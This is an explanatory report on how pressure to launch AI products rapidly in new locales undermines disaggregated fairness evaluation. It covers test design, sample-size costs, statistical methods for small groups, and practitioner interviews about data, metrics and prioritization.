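# Commercial deployment pressure and fairness testing: how rapid release in new markets affects disaggregated evaluation

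## Disaggregated evaluation and launches in new markets

Disaggregated evaluation measures how well an AI system works for different groups of people and reports a separate result for each group. Developers more commonly report an aggregate score, which averages performance over all users or test items. Other fields have reported results by group for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be reported separately by race, gender and age, as Barocas, Guo and colleagues note in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), a guide to the choices involved in designing such tests.

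Suppose a product answers correctly 95% of the time for nine users in ten, and 75% of the time for the rest. Its aggregate score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93%, which hides the fact that the smaller group gets a wrong answer to one request in four, five times the rate for everyone else. The aggregate can also stay the same while the gap grows. If an update raises the majority's accuracy by one point, to 96%, and lowers the minority's by nine, to 66%, the score is still 93%. The score also depends on each group's share of the test set, which may differ from its share of users. If the smaller group supplies only 2% of the test items, the original product scores 94.6%.

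A performance disparity is a difference in how well a system works for two groups. It is one kind of fairness-related harm, which is harm to people because a system treats or serves their group worse. Other kinds, such as output that demeans a group, require different tests. Evaluations still usually report aggregate scores, including on leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models. Letting readers re-rank models by the users or topics they care about has received little attention, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026).

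### Designing the test

A company about to launch a voice assistant in Brazil might want to know whether it works equally well for everyone there. Several of the decisions that Barocas and colleagues list could change the answer.

A team planning a disaggregated evaluation has to decide what it wants to learn. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps, while a confirmatory one tests whether a particular gap exists. Confirmatory evaluation requires a hypothesis stated in advance and a way to account for other factors that affect the result, such as microphones, background noise and the kinds of request people make. This is hard enough that Barocas and colleagues class most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. The distinction matters for a launch decision because an exploratory evaluation that finds no gap does not show that none exists.

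The timing of an evaluation tends to depend on who runs it. First-party evaluation, by the developer, can take place before release and draw on full knowledge of the system's parts and intended uses. Third-party evaluation, by outsiders such as academics or journalists, usually has to wait until the product is on sale, and the outsiders see only the system's inputs and outputs. Their findings are more credible, though, and developers seldom publish their own. Some first-party results appear in a system card (also called a model card), the developer's report of tests of a model at release. Others never leave the company, so the lack of a published result does not prove that the developer ran no test. Only a test before release can act as a release gate, a condition that a product must meet before it may launch.

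The company must also decide which part of the system to test. Speech recognition combines an acoustic model, which handles sounds, with a language model, which handles likely sequences of words. Testing the whole system shows what users will experience, while testing the parts helps find the cause of a failure. A poor choice of what to test can hide a failure completely. If a test of face identification uses only images in which a detector has already found a face, the results leave out everyone the detector misses. The company would make the same mistake in Brazil if it tested only recordings in which the assistant activated when someone called it. Testing in people's homes would reveal the missed activations, but it costs more than testing in a laboratory.

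Choosing the groups is more contentious. Race and gender are social categories whose meaning varies from country to country, while skin tone and hairstyle are visible to an observer. The social categories affect people's lives more, but to use them the company must either ask people or guess, and people may reject the label it guesses. Groups also overlap. Gender Shades, a test of commercial systems that classify gender from photographs, found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Nobody can cover every combination, as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) acknowledges, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

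Speech recognition has a standard metric, word error rate, but many products have no metric as widely accepted, and a metric can miss a disparity entirely. For example, a face-recognition lock on an office door might shut out employees at the same rate in every group but let in strangers at very different rates. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) systematically compared metrics and found so much conflict between them that it described fairness evaluation as unstable under current practices. The way results are presented also affects how large a disparity seems. The gap between error rates of 1% and 10% sounds modest when reported as nine percentage points, but much larger when reported as a factor of ten.

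### What the test data must contain

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021), a study of ten product teams, says that the data must include enough items from each group, each with a label identifying its group. The items must also capture realistic variation within each group, with labels for anything else that might affect performance, such as the lighting in a photograph. The need for variation is easy to overlook. The company would learn little about northeasterners from a thousand recordings made in Brazil's Northeast if every speaker were a university student in Recife.

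Barocas and colleagues describe four ways to get such data, some of which suit a new market much better than others. Reusing an existing dataset is quick and cheap, but the groups of interest may be scarce or unlabelled: in two existing face datasets, women with darker skin made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. Scraping the web takes longer and raises licensing and consent problems. Data from the product in use reflects the real population, but a company that has not yet launched in Brazil has no Brazilian users to supply it, unless it runs a pilot or finds records that someone else has kept. Recruiting people and collecting data from them directly gives by far the most control, but it is so slow and expensive that it may be feasible only for teams with extensive resources. A company with a launch date to meet therefore has to choose between cheap data that it can get soon and suitable data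 that takes longer to collect.

Institutions that want to monitor their systems by race or ethnicity must first solve what *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) calls a demographic data problem. They often lack this information and holding it creates a risk of misuse, and more time before a launch does not remove these obstacles.

Disaggregated evaluation can mislead even when the data are well labelled. Researchers at Google, New York University and MIT showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal world. When the sample is skewed, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the tester makes explicit assumptions about how the skew arose. For instance, if the company's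 northeastern volunteers all own expensive phones, the test will measure only how well the assistant serves northeasterners who own such phones.

### How a product enters a new locale

Companies usually plan these launches by locale, meaning a language as used in a country or region, such as Brazilian Portuguese. Many also sort countries or languages into ranked market tiers to decide which get a product or resources first.

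Companies can expand AI products into new markets quickly. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for its devices, began with US English alone and supported 16 languages about a year later (9to5Mac, *Apple Intelligence expands to many new languages in iOS 26.1*). For Siri AI, its new assistant, Apple started with English in 2026 and scheduled French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October (Bonifacic, *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, 2026). In June 2026, Google brought Gemini in Chrome, the AI assistant in its browser, to Latin America, the Middle East and Africa at once (Dent, *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East*, 2026). Companies then seek revenue from new users. In October, Google extended advertising in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries, including India, Kenya,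 Nigeria and Pakistan (Sood, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, 2026).

Amazon and Apple have each described parts of how they prepare to launch in a new locale. The work starts with translation and other substitutes for local data. When Amazon prepared its voice assistant Alexa for Hindi, US Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese in 2019, it had no customer requests in those locales to learn from. According to *Tools for generating synthetic data helped bootstrap Alexa's new-language releases*, its teams wrote sample requests, and machine translation could convert training data from older locales. Crowd workers and multilingual customers could supply further examples. From 50 or 60 sample requests, one tool might then derive about a hundred rules and generate several thousand sentences in seconds. A linguist would have needed a day to write the rules and another day to apply them.

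These sentences were for training the system, but a team that needs test data for a new locale faces the same shortage and can use the same shortcuts. However, the tools recombine patterns already in the samples. If no contributor phrases requests the way people do in the rural Northeast, several thousand generated sentences are unlikely to include that phrasing.

In a technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence, Apple (2025) says it adds languages in phases to keep quality high and avoid making existing ones worse. Its raters found translated prompts unnatural, so it collected hundreds of prompts in each language from native speakers. Human graders judged whether replies sounded native to the user's locale, for example by using "football" when a British user asked about sport. For safety tests, Apple combined machine translation and synthetic data with corrections by native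 speakers, and it had people try to provoke harmful output to find risks specific to each locale.

That is a serious amount of local work, and a phased launch allows time for it, but the checks are still by locale. Apple reported its human comparisons of text replies for US English, for English elsewhere, and for a pool of seven languages, including Portuguese and Korean. It gave no results by demographic group. Because the pooled figure is an average, strong results in French and Spanish could hide a weak one in Korean. Apple may well have more detailed results that it did not publish.

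A test by group would fit most naturally in the quality check, just before the launch decision, when the company already has local prompts and native-speaking graders. But the company has to ask about region, age or gender earlier, when it recruits the people who write its prompts or record its speech. Otherwise nobody can split the scores by group afterwards. Unless the launch decision depends on the test, a team could find a 20-point gap in week ten and still ship in week eleven. Testing after launch lets the company use real users' data, but exposes those users to the gap in the meantime.

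Some developers already run part of this loop. The team behind FarmerChat, an advice service for farmers, built reference transcripts from its users' recordings and scored each new speech-recognition model against them. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) reports that the models differed substantially and the team could then pick the best one for each language.

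### Language, country and demographic group

FarmerChat's test counts as a disaggregated evaluation because a tester may split performance by any set of groups. However, scores by language cannot replace scores by demographic group, and neither grouping matches a list of countries. "Market doesn't mean language," one product manager told Madaio and colleagues. For example, Apple added French to Siri AI in October 2026, but the assistant remained unavailable on iPhones in the European Union, including France, according to a company statement quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026).

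A system can also perform differently for demographic groups within the same country and language. Stanford researchers tested five commercial speech-recognition systems in the United States and found much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. They also compared recordings of Black and white people speaking identical sequences of words, which, as Barocas and colleagues explain, allowed them to trace the gap to how the systems processed sound. A single score for US English would have hidden this gap. Similarly, a single score for Hindi in India would average over speakers of every caste.

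Disaggregated evaluation is harder in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, speech or test data, however many people speak them. A company that struggles to assemble one decent test set for a language will struggle more to assemble one for each dialect. A product can therefore expand from one language to sixteen and pass a check in each without its makers knowing how well it serves different groups of speakers within any of them.

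### The claim about launch pressure

Madaio and colleagues argue that incentives to deploy quickly in new places work against disaggregated evaluation through their effects on data, priorities and resources. A team in a hurry tests with whatever data it has, perhaps from its own employees, who may speak and write quite differently from people in the new market. It prioritizes groups in the top market tiers and paying customers over other direct stakeholders. (A direct stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is directly affected by someone else's use of it, whether or not they pay for it, such as a person whose bank transfer a fraud detector wrongly blocks.) When the team puts its money, staff and time into the next launch, it has little left for testing the previous one.

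It is harder to show that rapid release causes gaps in disaggregated evaluation than to show that many tests are missing, because privacy rules, absent group labels and lack of expertise would hold back even a team with no deadline. The best evidence would come from comparing similar teams working to different deadlines. Without that comparison, each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the claim.

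Statistical theory can show how much data each extra group requires, and so whether new markets must strain a fixed budget, but not how a company spends that budget. Interviews and surveys record what practitioners, the people who build or manage AI products, believe is holding them back. Practitioners know the deadlines at first hand, but they may also blame deadlines for the lack of tests that nobody would have run anyway. Internal documents can show how the money was spent, but only at the few companies whose documents have become public. Published evaluation reports show what developers tested and were willing to publish. Outside tests can establish that a disparity reached users, but not why, since the company may have missed it, or found it and launched anyway. Laws that require tests by group are the closest thing to an experiment. If companies that had cited lack of time produce the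 tests once a law requires them, and still launch on schedule, then time was probably not the main obstacle.

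## What testing each group costs as markets are added

### Test items per group

A company that compares two groups has to test enough items from each to tell a real gap from chance. The usual approximation for the number of items per group, n, is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracy rates in the two groups, while z₁ and z₂ depend on how much error the company will accept. Setting z₁ at 1.96 gives a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (5% significance). Setting z₂ at 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power).

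Suppose the voice assistant handles 90% of requests correctly for one group and 85% for another. Then (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the squared gap is 0.0025. The company needs about 683 items from each group to detect the gap. Testing six groups in each of 40 locales means 240 combinations of group and locale, which need about 164,000 labelled items in total. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more items, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

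| True accuracy in the two groups | Items per group | Six groups, one locale | Six groups, 40 locales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 197 | 1,182 | about 47,000 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 4,098 | about 164,000 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,839 | 23,034 | about 921,000 |

Suppose the company starts in five locales with 20,490 items, just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and then expands to 40 locales without increasing its test budget. Each cell now gets 85 items, and the chance of detecting a five-point gap falls to about one in six. The gap would have to be about 16 points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The company could still report a score for all 240 cells, but without margins of error, readers would not know how imprecise the scores were. The aggregate score over the same 20,490 items would still be accurate to within about 0.4 points.

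The company needs about 164,000 new items to enter 40 locales, whether it takes one year or eight. Speed matters because budgets are annual. Entering five locales a year spreads the work out to about 20,500 new items each year.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the items are independent. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed the recordings from the Stanford test of commercial speech recognition. The matched set had 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found evidence of an effect specific to combinations of race and gender. When they first averaged each speaker's results, the margins of error grew substantially and that evidence disappeared, although the differences by race and by gender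 remained. A company that pays 20 people to record 34 requests each has 680 recordings, but its sample is still only 20 speakers.

Rare groups are even harder to test. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 patients from US hospital records of people with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. At that rate, finding 683 Hispanic women over 80 would take nearly 570,000 patients, about ten times the number of people in the records they sampled. A company testing a group this rare has to recruit its members deliberately.

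More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If the company compares five groups with a reference group in each of 40 locales, it makes 200 comparisons. At a 5% threshold, about ten of them will look like real gaps even if the assistant serves every group equally well. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 200, but then each group needs about 1,765 items and the total rises to about 424,000. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing models that predict patients' risk, uses a milder correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps reported. It also flags groups that are too small instead of testing them, so that readers don't mistake missing data for evidence of no disparity.

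How often the company has to pay depends on the product. For speech recognition, it can transcribe its recordings once and score every later version automatically. For an assistant that gives open-ended answers, people may have to grade new answers each time the model changes. Running the tests can be expensive too. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a cost of $9,337 to put one language model through HELM, a large set of benchmarks.

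### How a team divides its time

The formula gives the cost of testing every group, but a team may choose not to test them all even when it has the resources. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of choice in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), an economic model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a larger reward for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. Their best-known example is teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if schools pay them based on pupils' test scores.

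An employer who values both tasks should therefore reward the measured one less than its value alone would justify. When the employer cannot measure the second task at all, the best reward for the first is proportional to B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the effort the worker takes from the second for each unit added to the first. If k is 1 and the tasks are equally valuable, the best reward is zero and the employer should pay a fixed wage. A fixed wage makes sense only if people will do some of the unmeasured task without a bonus, as Holmström and Milgrom assume.

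A company can easily check whether a product went on sale in Brazil by October. The benefits of a disaggregated evaluation are much harder to count, because many of them are complaints that the evaluation prevented.

A toy version of the model illustrates how strong the effect could be. A team has T hours and spends e of them on testing and the rest on shipping. It gains b from each hour of shipping and 2v√e from testing, so its total payoff is b(T − e) + 2v√e, and the first hours of testing are worth more than later ones. Another hour of testing adds v/√e but gives up b from shipping, so the team stops testing when the two are equal, at e = (v/b)². If v is 10 and b is 1, the team tests for 100 hours. If management doubles the reward for shipping, it tests for 25. The original 100 hours would give each of five locales 20 hours, while 25 hours spread over 40 locales gives each less than 40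 minutes.

Testing falls to exactly a quarter because of the square root, and a different curve would give a different fall. Testing per locale thins out as locales are added because of a more questionable assumption, that the team values its testing as a whole. If it valued each locale's tests separately, it would spend (v/b)² hours on each locale, and total testing would grow with each launch until the team ran out of hours.

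The solution does not depend on T. Once the team has more than (v/b)² hours, it spends every additional hour on shipping, so postponing the deadline produces no extra testing. If real teams behave this way, giving more time to practitioners who complain of having too little may not lead them to test more.

### Whether attention follows money

A company that loses sales when its product fails has a commercial reason to test, and that reason is stronger where customers spend more. In the toy model, v would be higher for richer markets. We would therefore expect developers' attention to a language to depend more on how much money its speakers have than on how many speakers there are, as the market tiers that practitioners describe also suggest.

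Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, checked this for academic research. They estimated how many papers in the field's main archive dealt with each language, and compared how well that number was predicted by the language's number of users and by the approximate GDP associated with them. They assigned each language a share of its country's GDP equal to its share of the population. For example, Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl received 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. GDP predicted the number of papers with substantially less error than the number of users did.

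The two predictors are hard to separate because large groups of speakers tend to have large economies. The GDP figures also assume that Nahuatl speakers earn the Mexican average, which they probably do not. Most importantly for the claim about launch pressure, Blasi and colleagues counted research papers, and companies build and test much of their technology without publishing papers about it.

They also scored how well existing technology served each language, with 1 as the best possible result. For translation from English, the worldwide average was 0.25 when they weighted languages by number of speakers, but only about 0.005 when every language counted equally. So developers had given some weight to numbers of speakers. Swahili question-answering systems worked about 10% less well for coastal speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

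Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) covered many more languages in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, which examined 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with around 31 million. A combined measure of socioeconomic conditions and digital infrastructure helped to predict the number of models even after they accounted for each language's existing AI resources. They found a similar concentration when they counted test benchmarks in research papers, which relate more directly to who gets tested.

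Money explains only part of the pattern. Latin and Ancient Greek have more models than their speaker numbers would predict, despite having almost no commercial market. Several Saami languages also have more than predicted, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to European support for minority languages. Some languages spoken in wealthy places such as California and Queensland are among the 2,171 that have no models. Official status, academic interest and existing text all attract developers, and the main languages of rich countries tend to have more of each.

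The World Bank's 2026 figures show the same imbalance in web text and in the use of AI. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, and *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) describes a large shortage of text in languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries. Mahler notes in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* that even languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have this shortage. In May 2025, ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones, and eight times as many as in lower-middle-income ones. Part of the difference comes from people using other services, particularly in China, and part from the cost of mobile data and a lack of digital skills.

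Language also seems to matter. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) estimates that the share of people using AI in these countries is about 20% lower than their economic and demographic conditions would predict. The researchers suspect that poor performance puts people off. If so, a company that skips tests in these markets may see few users there, then cite the low numbers as a reason to skip the next round of tests.

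### Borrowing data from other groups

The figure of 683 items assumes that a company learns about each group only from that group's own items. But if it has few recordings of older women in Recife, its results for other older people and other women are still informative. Statisticians have used this idea for decades in surveys that reach only a few people in each small area. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is a blend:

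estimate = w × (the group's own score) + (1 − w) × (the score predicted from other groups)

The weight w is s² ÷ (s² + d), where s² is the variance of true scores across groups and d is the variance due to chance in this group's own score. Suppose the assistant gets 21 of 30 requests (70%) right for one group, the other groups' results predict 90%, and true scores typically differ from such predictions by about five points. Then s² is 0.0025, d is 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30 = 0.007, and w is about 0.26, which gives a blended estimate of 85%. If the group's 70% score came from 700 requests instead, w would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 72%.

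Such blending reduces error on average, because extreme scores from 30 requests are usually due partly to chance. But if the assistant really fails this group 30% of the time, blending makes a 20-point gap look like a five-point one.

Herlihy and colleagues use a version called structured regression. They predict each group's score from its characteristics, such as age, race and gender, and from other features such as the length of a recording. A penalty term, which they tune on the data, sets how much weight the group's own score gets. On the diabetes records, this was considerably more accurate than scoring each group alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. It also narrowed the margins of error by up to 20%. Because margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, a 20% reduction would let testers use about 437 items instead of 683, or about 105,000 instead of 164,000. That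 is a worthwhile reduction, but it still leaves many items to test, and 20% is the best result from a method tested in only two domains. For one measure, the share of patients needing care whom the model missed, the margins stayed so wide that Herlihy and colleagues called the data inconclusive and warned against reading them as proof of equality.

In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) also use results from other customers of the same AI model, who need only share their averages and sample sizes. A company could use the method across its own locales in the same way. To test it, they trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then estimated its accuracy by race, sex and age in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the error of scoring each group alone, which would otherwise take about four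 times as much data. It did worse in two of the 50 places. On English speech recognition, where the "customers" were clusters of recordings with similar words, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Hindi and Brazilian Portuguese markets have less in common than US states, which share a language and a census form, or the speech clusters, which Khodak and colleagues deliberately mixed to make them more alike. SureMap also assumes roughly bell-shaped errors and the same underlying variability in every group, and it lost its advantage over earlier methods on a measure with more extreme errors. Khodak and colleagues warn that its estimates lean towards less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. Lowering the average error therefore does not necessarily improve the chance of finding the group that the product fails.

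Kawano and colleagues also use an automatic prediction of the result for every item, which they correct using a smaller set of properly graded items. The prediction might come from an AI judge or from earlier models' results on the same question. They tested this by estimating a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded items for each. With good predictions, the typical error fell from 8.2 percentage points to 5.9, about the same improvement as doubling the number of graded items. Pooling the results without predictions barely reduced the error.

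Good predictions are hard to get in a new market, because an AI judge that is weak in a language will also predict other systems' mistakes in it poorly. Kawano and colleagues found that weak predictions, used without an adjustment for their quality, raised the error from 8.2 points to more than 10. Their method also requires a random sample in which every item had a known chance of selection, and a company cannot draw one from users it does not yet have. When they simulated a skewed sample by making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be picked as others, collecting more data did not remove the bias. Their categories were kinds of task and conversation, so the savings could differ for demographic groups.

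These methods work best for a company that already has plenty of results from similar groups, so they help more with the tenth Spanish-speaking market than with the first Yoruba-speaking one.

### Why equal scores can mislead

Even a company that could afford all 164,000 items could not judge fairness from overall scores alone, because groups may use the assistant in different conditions. Suppose group A makes half its requests from quiet rooms and half from noisy ones, and the assistant gets 95% right in quiet and 75% in noise, for an overall score of 85%. Group B makes 90% of its requests from quiet rooms, and the assistant gets 88% right in quiet and 58% in noise. Its overall score for group B is also 85%, although it serves group B worse in both settings. If it did as well for B as for A in each setting, B would score 93%, and the eight-point gap would come entirely from B making a larger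 share of its requests from quiet rooms.

The proofs in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* concern models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will fall ill. Even the best possible model usually has different error rates for groups whose risks differ. If it can use group membership, its risk scores will mean the same thing in every group, so that, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk in each group will fall ill. But the share of ill people it identifies will generally still vary between groups, and forcing those shares to match would make the predictions worse for some people.

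One response is to reweight the results so that both groups have the same mix of conditions, such as quiet and noisy rooms, before comparing them. This is useful if the company wants to know whether the assistant handles one group's speech worse. But if group A lives in noisier homes, its members still get a worse product, and as Herlihy and colleagues point out, an innocent explanation for a gap does not lessen the harm. The explanation is still useful because engineers then know to work on background noise.

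If inclusion in the test data depends only on group membership or on characteristics the model uses, the best model for each group in the sample is also the best for that group in the whole population. This may not hold if inclusion also depends on the outcome, as when a hospital mainly follows up patients who fall ill again. Testers cannot detect this dependence from the collected data alone, however much they collect.

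To distinguish these cases, the company needs enough items from each group under each condition, such as in quiet and noisy rooms. Testing those two conditions separately would double its 240 cells to 480.

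## Interviews and workshops with ten product teams

The most direct evidence that pressure to launch displaces disaggregated evaluation comes from 33 practitioners on ten product teams. Madaio and colleagues interviewed a manager from each team, then helped seven of the teams plan an evaluation of their own product. Three of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, and the other two were university researchers interning in industry at the time.

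### How the study worked

The teams belonged to three technology companies of different sizes. They made two text-prediction tools, a chatbot, summarizers for documents and meetings, a tool that groups similar texts, a tool that extracts skills from résumés, a speech-to-text system, and systems that detect fraud and security threats. Participants included product managers, data scientists, software developers and designers. They took part on condition that their companies and products stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare their accounts with what the companies later released.

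The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how the team built its product and what fairness work it already did. Each of the seven teams then attended two 90-minute workshops by video. Working from the guide by Barocas and colleagues, a researcher led the team through five decisions: what counted as good performance, which uses and places to consider, which people the product was most likely to fail, what data the test would need, and how to judge the results.

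Two to six weeks passed between a team's workshops, and the researchers encouraged the teams to keep planning in the meantime. None did, although some had other fairness work under way. They may have been too busy, or assumed that planning would resume at the next session. They may also have thought they were already doing enough, like the team in the toy model that spends any extra time on shipping. The gap hardly tests that model, because the teams still had their other work to do.

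### Deciding what to measure and whom to ask

A few teams could reuse a standard metric such as word error rate, but most had none. One text-prediction team usually counted how often users accepted its suggestions. A manager on the team objected that "usage is not a success metric", because it did not show whether the feature achieved what they wanted.

Google's work on Gboard, its smartphone keyboard, shows how usage figures can mislead. Speakers of Frisian, a language of the Netherlands, could type with a Dutch keyboard, but it autocorrected their words into Dutch. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (van Esch, Sarbar et al., 2019) reports that some users around the world switched off every predictive feature because of this kind of mismatch. These users are not counted in a measure based on accepted suggestions, so the product's score may even improve when they turn the features off.

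The text-prediction team created measures of output quality and of how catastrophic failures were. But four of the seven workshop teams, including this one, had trouble agreeing on whether to use new metrics or their usual ones.

The fraud-detection team had a sharper dispute. Its fraud specialists wanted the strictest possible model, while the commercial side wanted one that did not flag almost every client. A team member said the argument nearly became a fight and the team eventually gave in to the commercial side. The technical manager said that the customer, here a money-transfer company, decides which metric is best. Nobody had consulted the people whose transfers the system might wrongly block. A later deadline would have given the team time to do so, but the customer would still have chosen the metric.

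Many participants wanted to consult the people their products affect, as well as experts on particular groups and dialects. But most teams dealt only with customers and users, and many approached users only for feedback on an existing product. Teams relied instead on their own members' experience. A manager on the text-prediction team worried that the harms the team looked for might not be the ones that customers experienced.

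Madaio and colleagues report that for many teams, the difficulty of consulting people came from incentives to deploy rapidly in new places. The product manager of the document-summarization team said that the team could not concentrate on one locale or language because it was launching in all of them at once. The team was under instructions to "ship more faster", the manager said, and anything that slowed it down would meet resistance.

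The mechanism is plausible because consultation, like collecting test data, has to start again in each locale. If one employee needs three weeks to find and interview suitable people in a locale, a company that enters 40 locales in a year needs more than two full-time employees for this alone, and they need to know whom to approach in each place.

### Collecting demographic data

When discussing data, participants talked mostly about privacy. A member of the résumé team doubted that the company had any approved way to collect the data needed for a fairness test. Under privacy rules, the team was supposed to avoid the personal information it needed for a representative test set. For some teams, existing agreements with customers were another obstacle, since collecting demographic data would require substantial changes to their engineering systems or data-sharing policies.

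Others did not know how to do it. An applied scientist on the text-prediction team was still wondering whether to pay for a focus group, and said the work was far from ready for other teams to use. A manager on the document-summarization team said the team had so little data of any kind that it took whatever it could get.

As a stopgap, three teams had asked, or were considering asking, their own colleagues to volunteer demographic details along with samples of their messages or other data. Participants recognized that the data would be mostly in English and would come from people who, as one put it, "type like us, talk like us". If a company asks 2,000 employees, 10% agree, and 2% of those are Brazilian, it has only four Brazilians, all technology company employees, to represent every region, age and class in Brazil.

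The conflict with privacy rules extends well beyond these ten teams. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organizations, most of them in the United States, whose work involved algorithmic fairness or the rules on demographic data. Almost all said that getting access to such data was a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had users' age and gender, but few practitioners outside hiring, healthcare and parts of finance had direct access to data on race.

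Much of this pattern comes from the law. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives extra protection to data on race but not to data on age, gender or region, and it influenced practice even at American companies. To be safe, legal and privacy teams often turned down requests for new data, whether or not the law forbade collecting it. In the United States, lenders must collect demographic data from mortgage applicants but are rarely allowed to for other credit. Two teams at the same bank could therefore have the same deadline, but only the mortgage team would have recorded data on race to test its models against.

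Some of the financial firms had moved the test from the product team to a compliance team with special access to the data. The compliance team checked each finished model and sent it back if it was discriminatory, which amounts to a release gate. But the engineers never saw the data and could be left unsure how their models affected different groups.

New markets also make fairness testing harder. A manager in the hiring industry told Andrus and colleagues that clients in another country did not consider demographics important, so it was hard to interest them in testing. Hiring was the only field in which the researchers heard of companies trying to collect data on race outside the United States.

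Practitioners said that more detailed or representative data could cost too much and take too long to obtain. But most of the obstacles they described would have stopped even a team with no deadline.

Getting around the privacy problem can take a lot of work. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, and those who have may differ from those who haven't. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* describes how LinkedIn's engineers instead estimate race and ethnicity from surname and location, using tables from the 2010 US census.

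Suppose that 60% of Americans with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that one in 10,000 Black Americans and four in 10,000 white Americans live in a certain area. The two weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so a member with that surname in that area has a 0.6 ÷ 2.2 = 27% chance of being Black and a 73% chance of being white. LinkedIn counts the member's result in both groups' averages, with a weight of 0.27 for Black members and 0.73 for white members. The team with the demographic estimates and the team with the product data exchange only encrypted records, and LinkedIn deletes the individual estimates afterwards.

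The engineers went through several designs before settling on this one. They rejected a statistical correction of the volunteers' data because it showed the direction of a disparity correctly but did not reliably estimate its size, and because they would have had to recalibrate it for every product.

The method works only where someone has published data on how race varies with surname and place. A company that had built it for the United States would need comparable tables for Brazil that use Brazilian racial categories. Each new country can bring a new data problem, even if the company expands slowly.

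### Choosing which groups to test first

Every team in the workshops listed more kinds of people than one evaluation could cover, so Madaio and colleagues asked the teams to set priorities. This caused more debate than any other part of the sessions, and the participants seldom agreed. The researchers identified four rules of thumb in the discussions.

Several participants wanted to start with the most severe harms, but they had no measurements of severity and would have to rely on their own impressions. One suggested multiplying severity by the affected group's share of users, which favours large groups. A failure with a severity of 10 that affects 1% of users would score 0.1, while a failure with a severity of 1 that affects 30% of users would score 0.3 and take priority. A participant on the meeting-summarization team raised this problem but had no solution.

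Teams also favoured groups for which they could easily get data or fix problems. A manager on the text-prediction team gave British English as an example of something it could fix quickly. The researchers point out, and the manager later acknowledged, that British English speakers are unlikely to get especially bad service or to be a marginalized group. Favouring easier cases can also benefit less privileged groups. The résumé team gave top priority to people who dictate their résumés because it was already working with an accessibility group.

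Participants also considered publicity. They imagined newspaper headlines, recalled the well-known bias in a résumé system at Amazon, and tried to anticipate which failures would go viral. One participant on the text-prediction team ranked speakers of African American English above British English speakers for both severity and bad publicity. Those two criteria therefore conflicted with the team's other one, ease, which favoured British English speakers.

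Worry about bad publicity can protect a marginalized group, but mainly one whose complaints reach a wide audience. People who do not use social media are less likely to reach one, as are, probably, users in a new market who complain in a language that nobody at headquarters reads.

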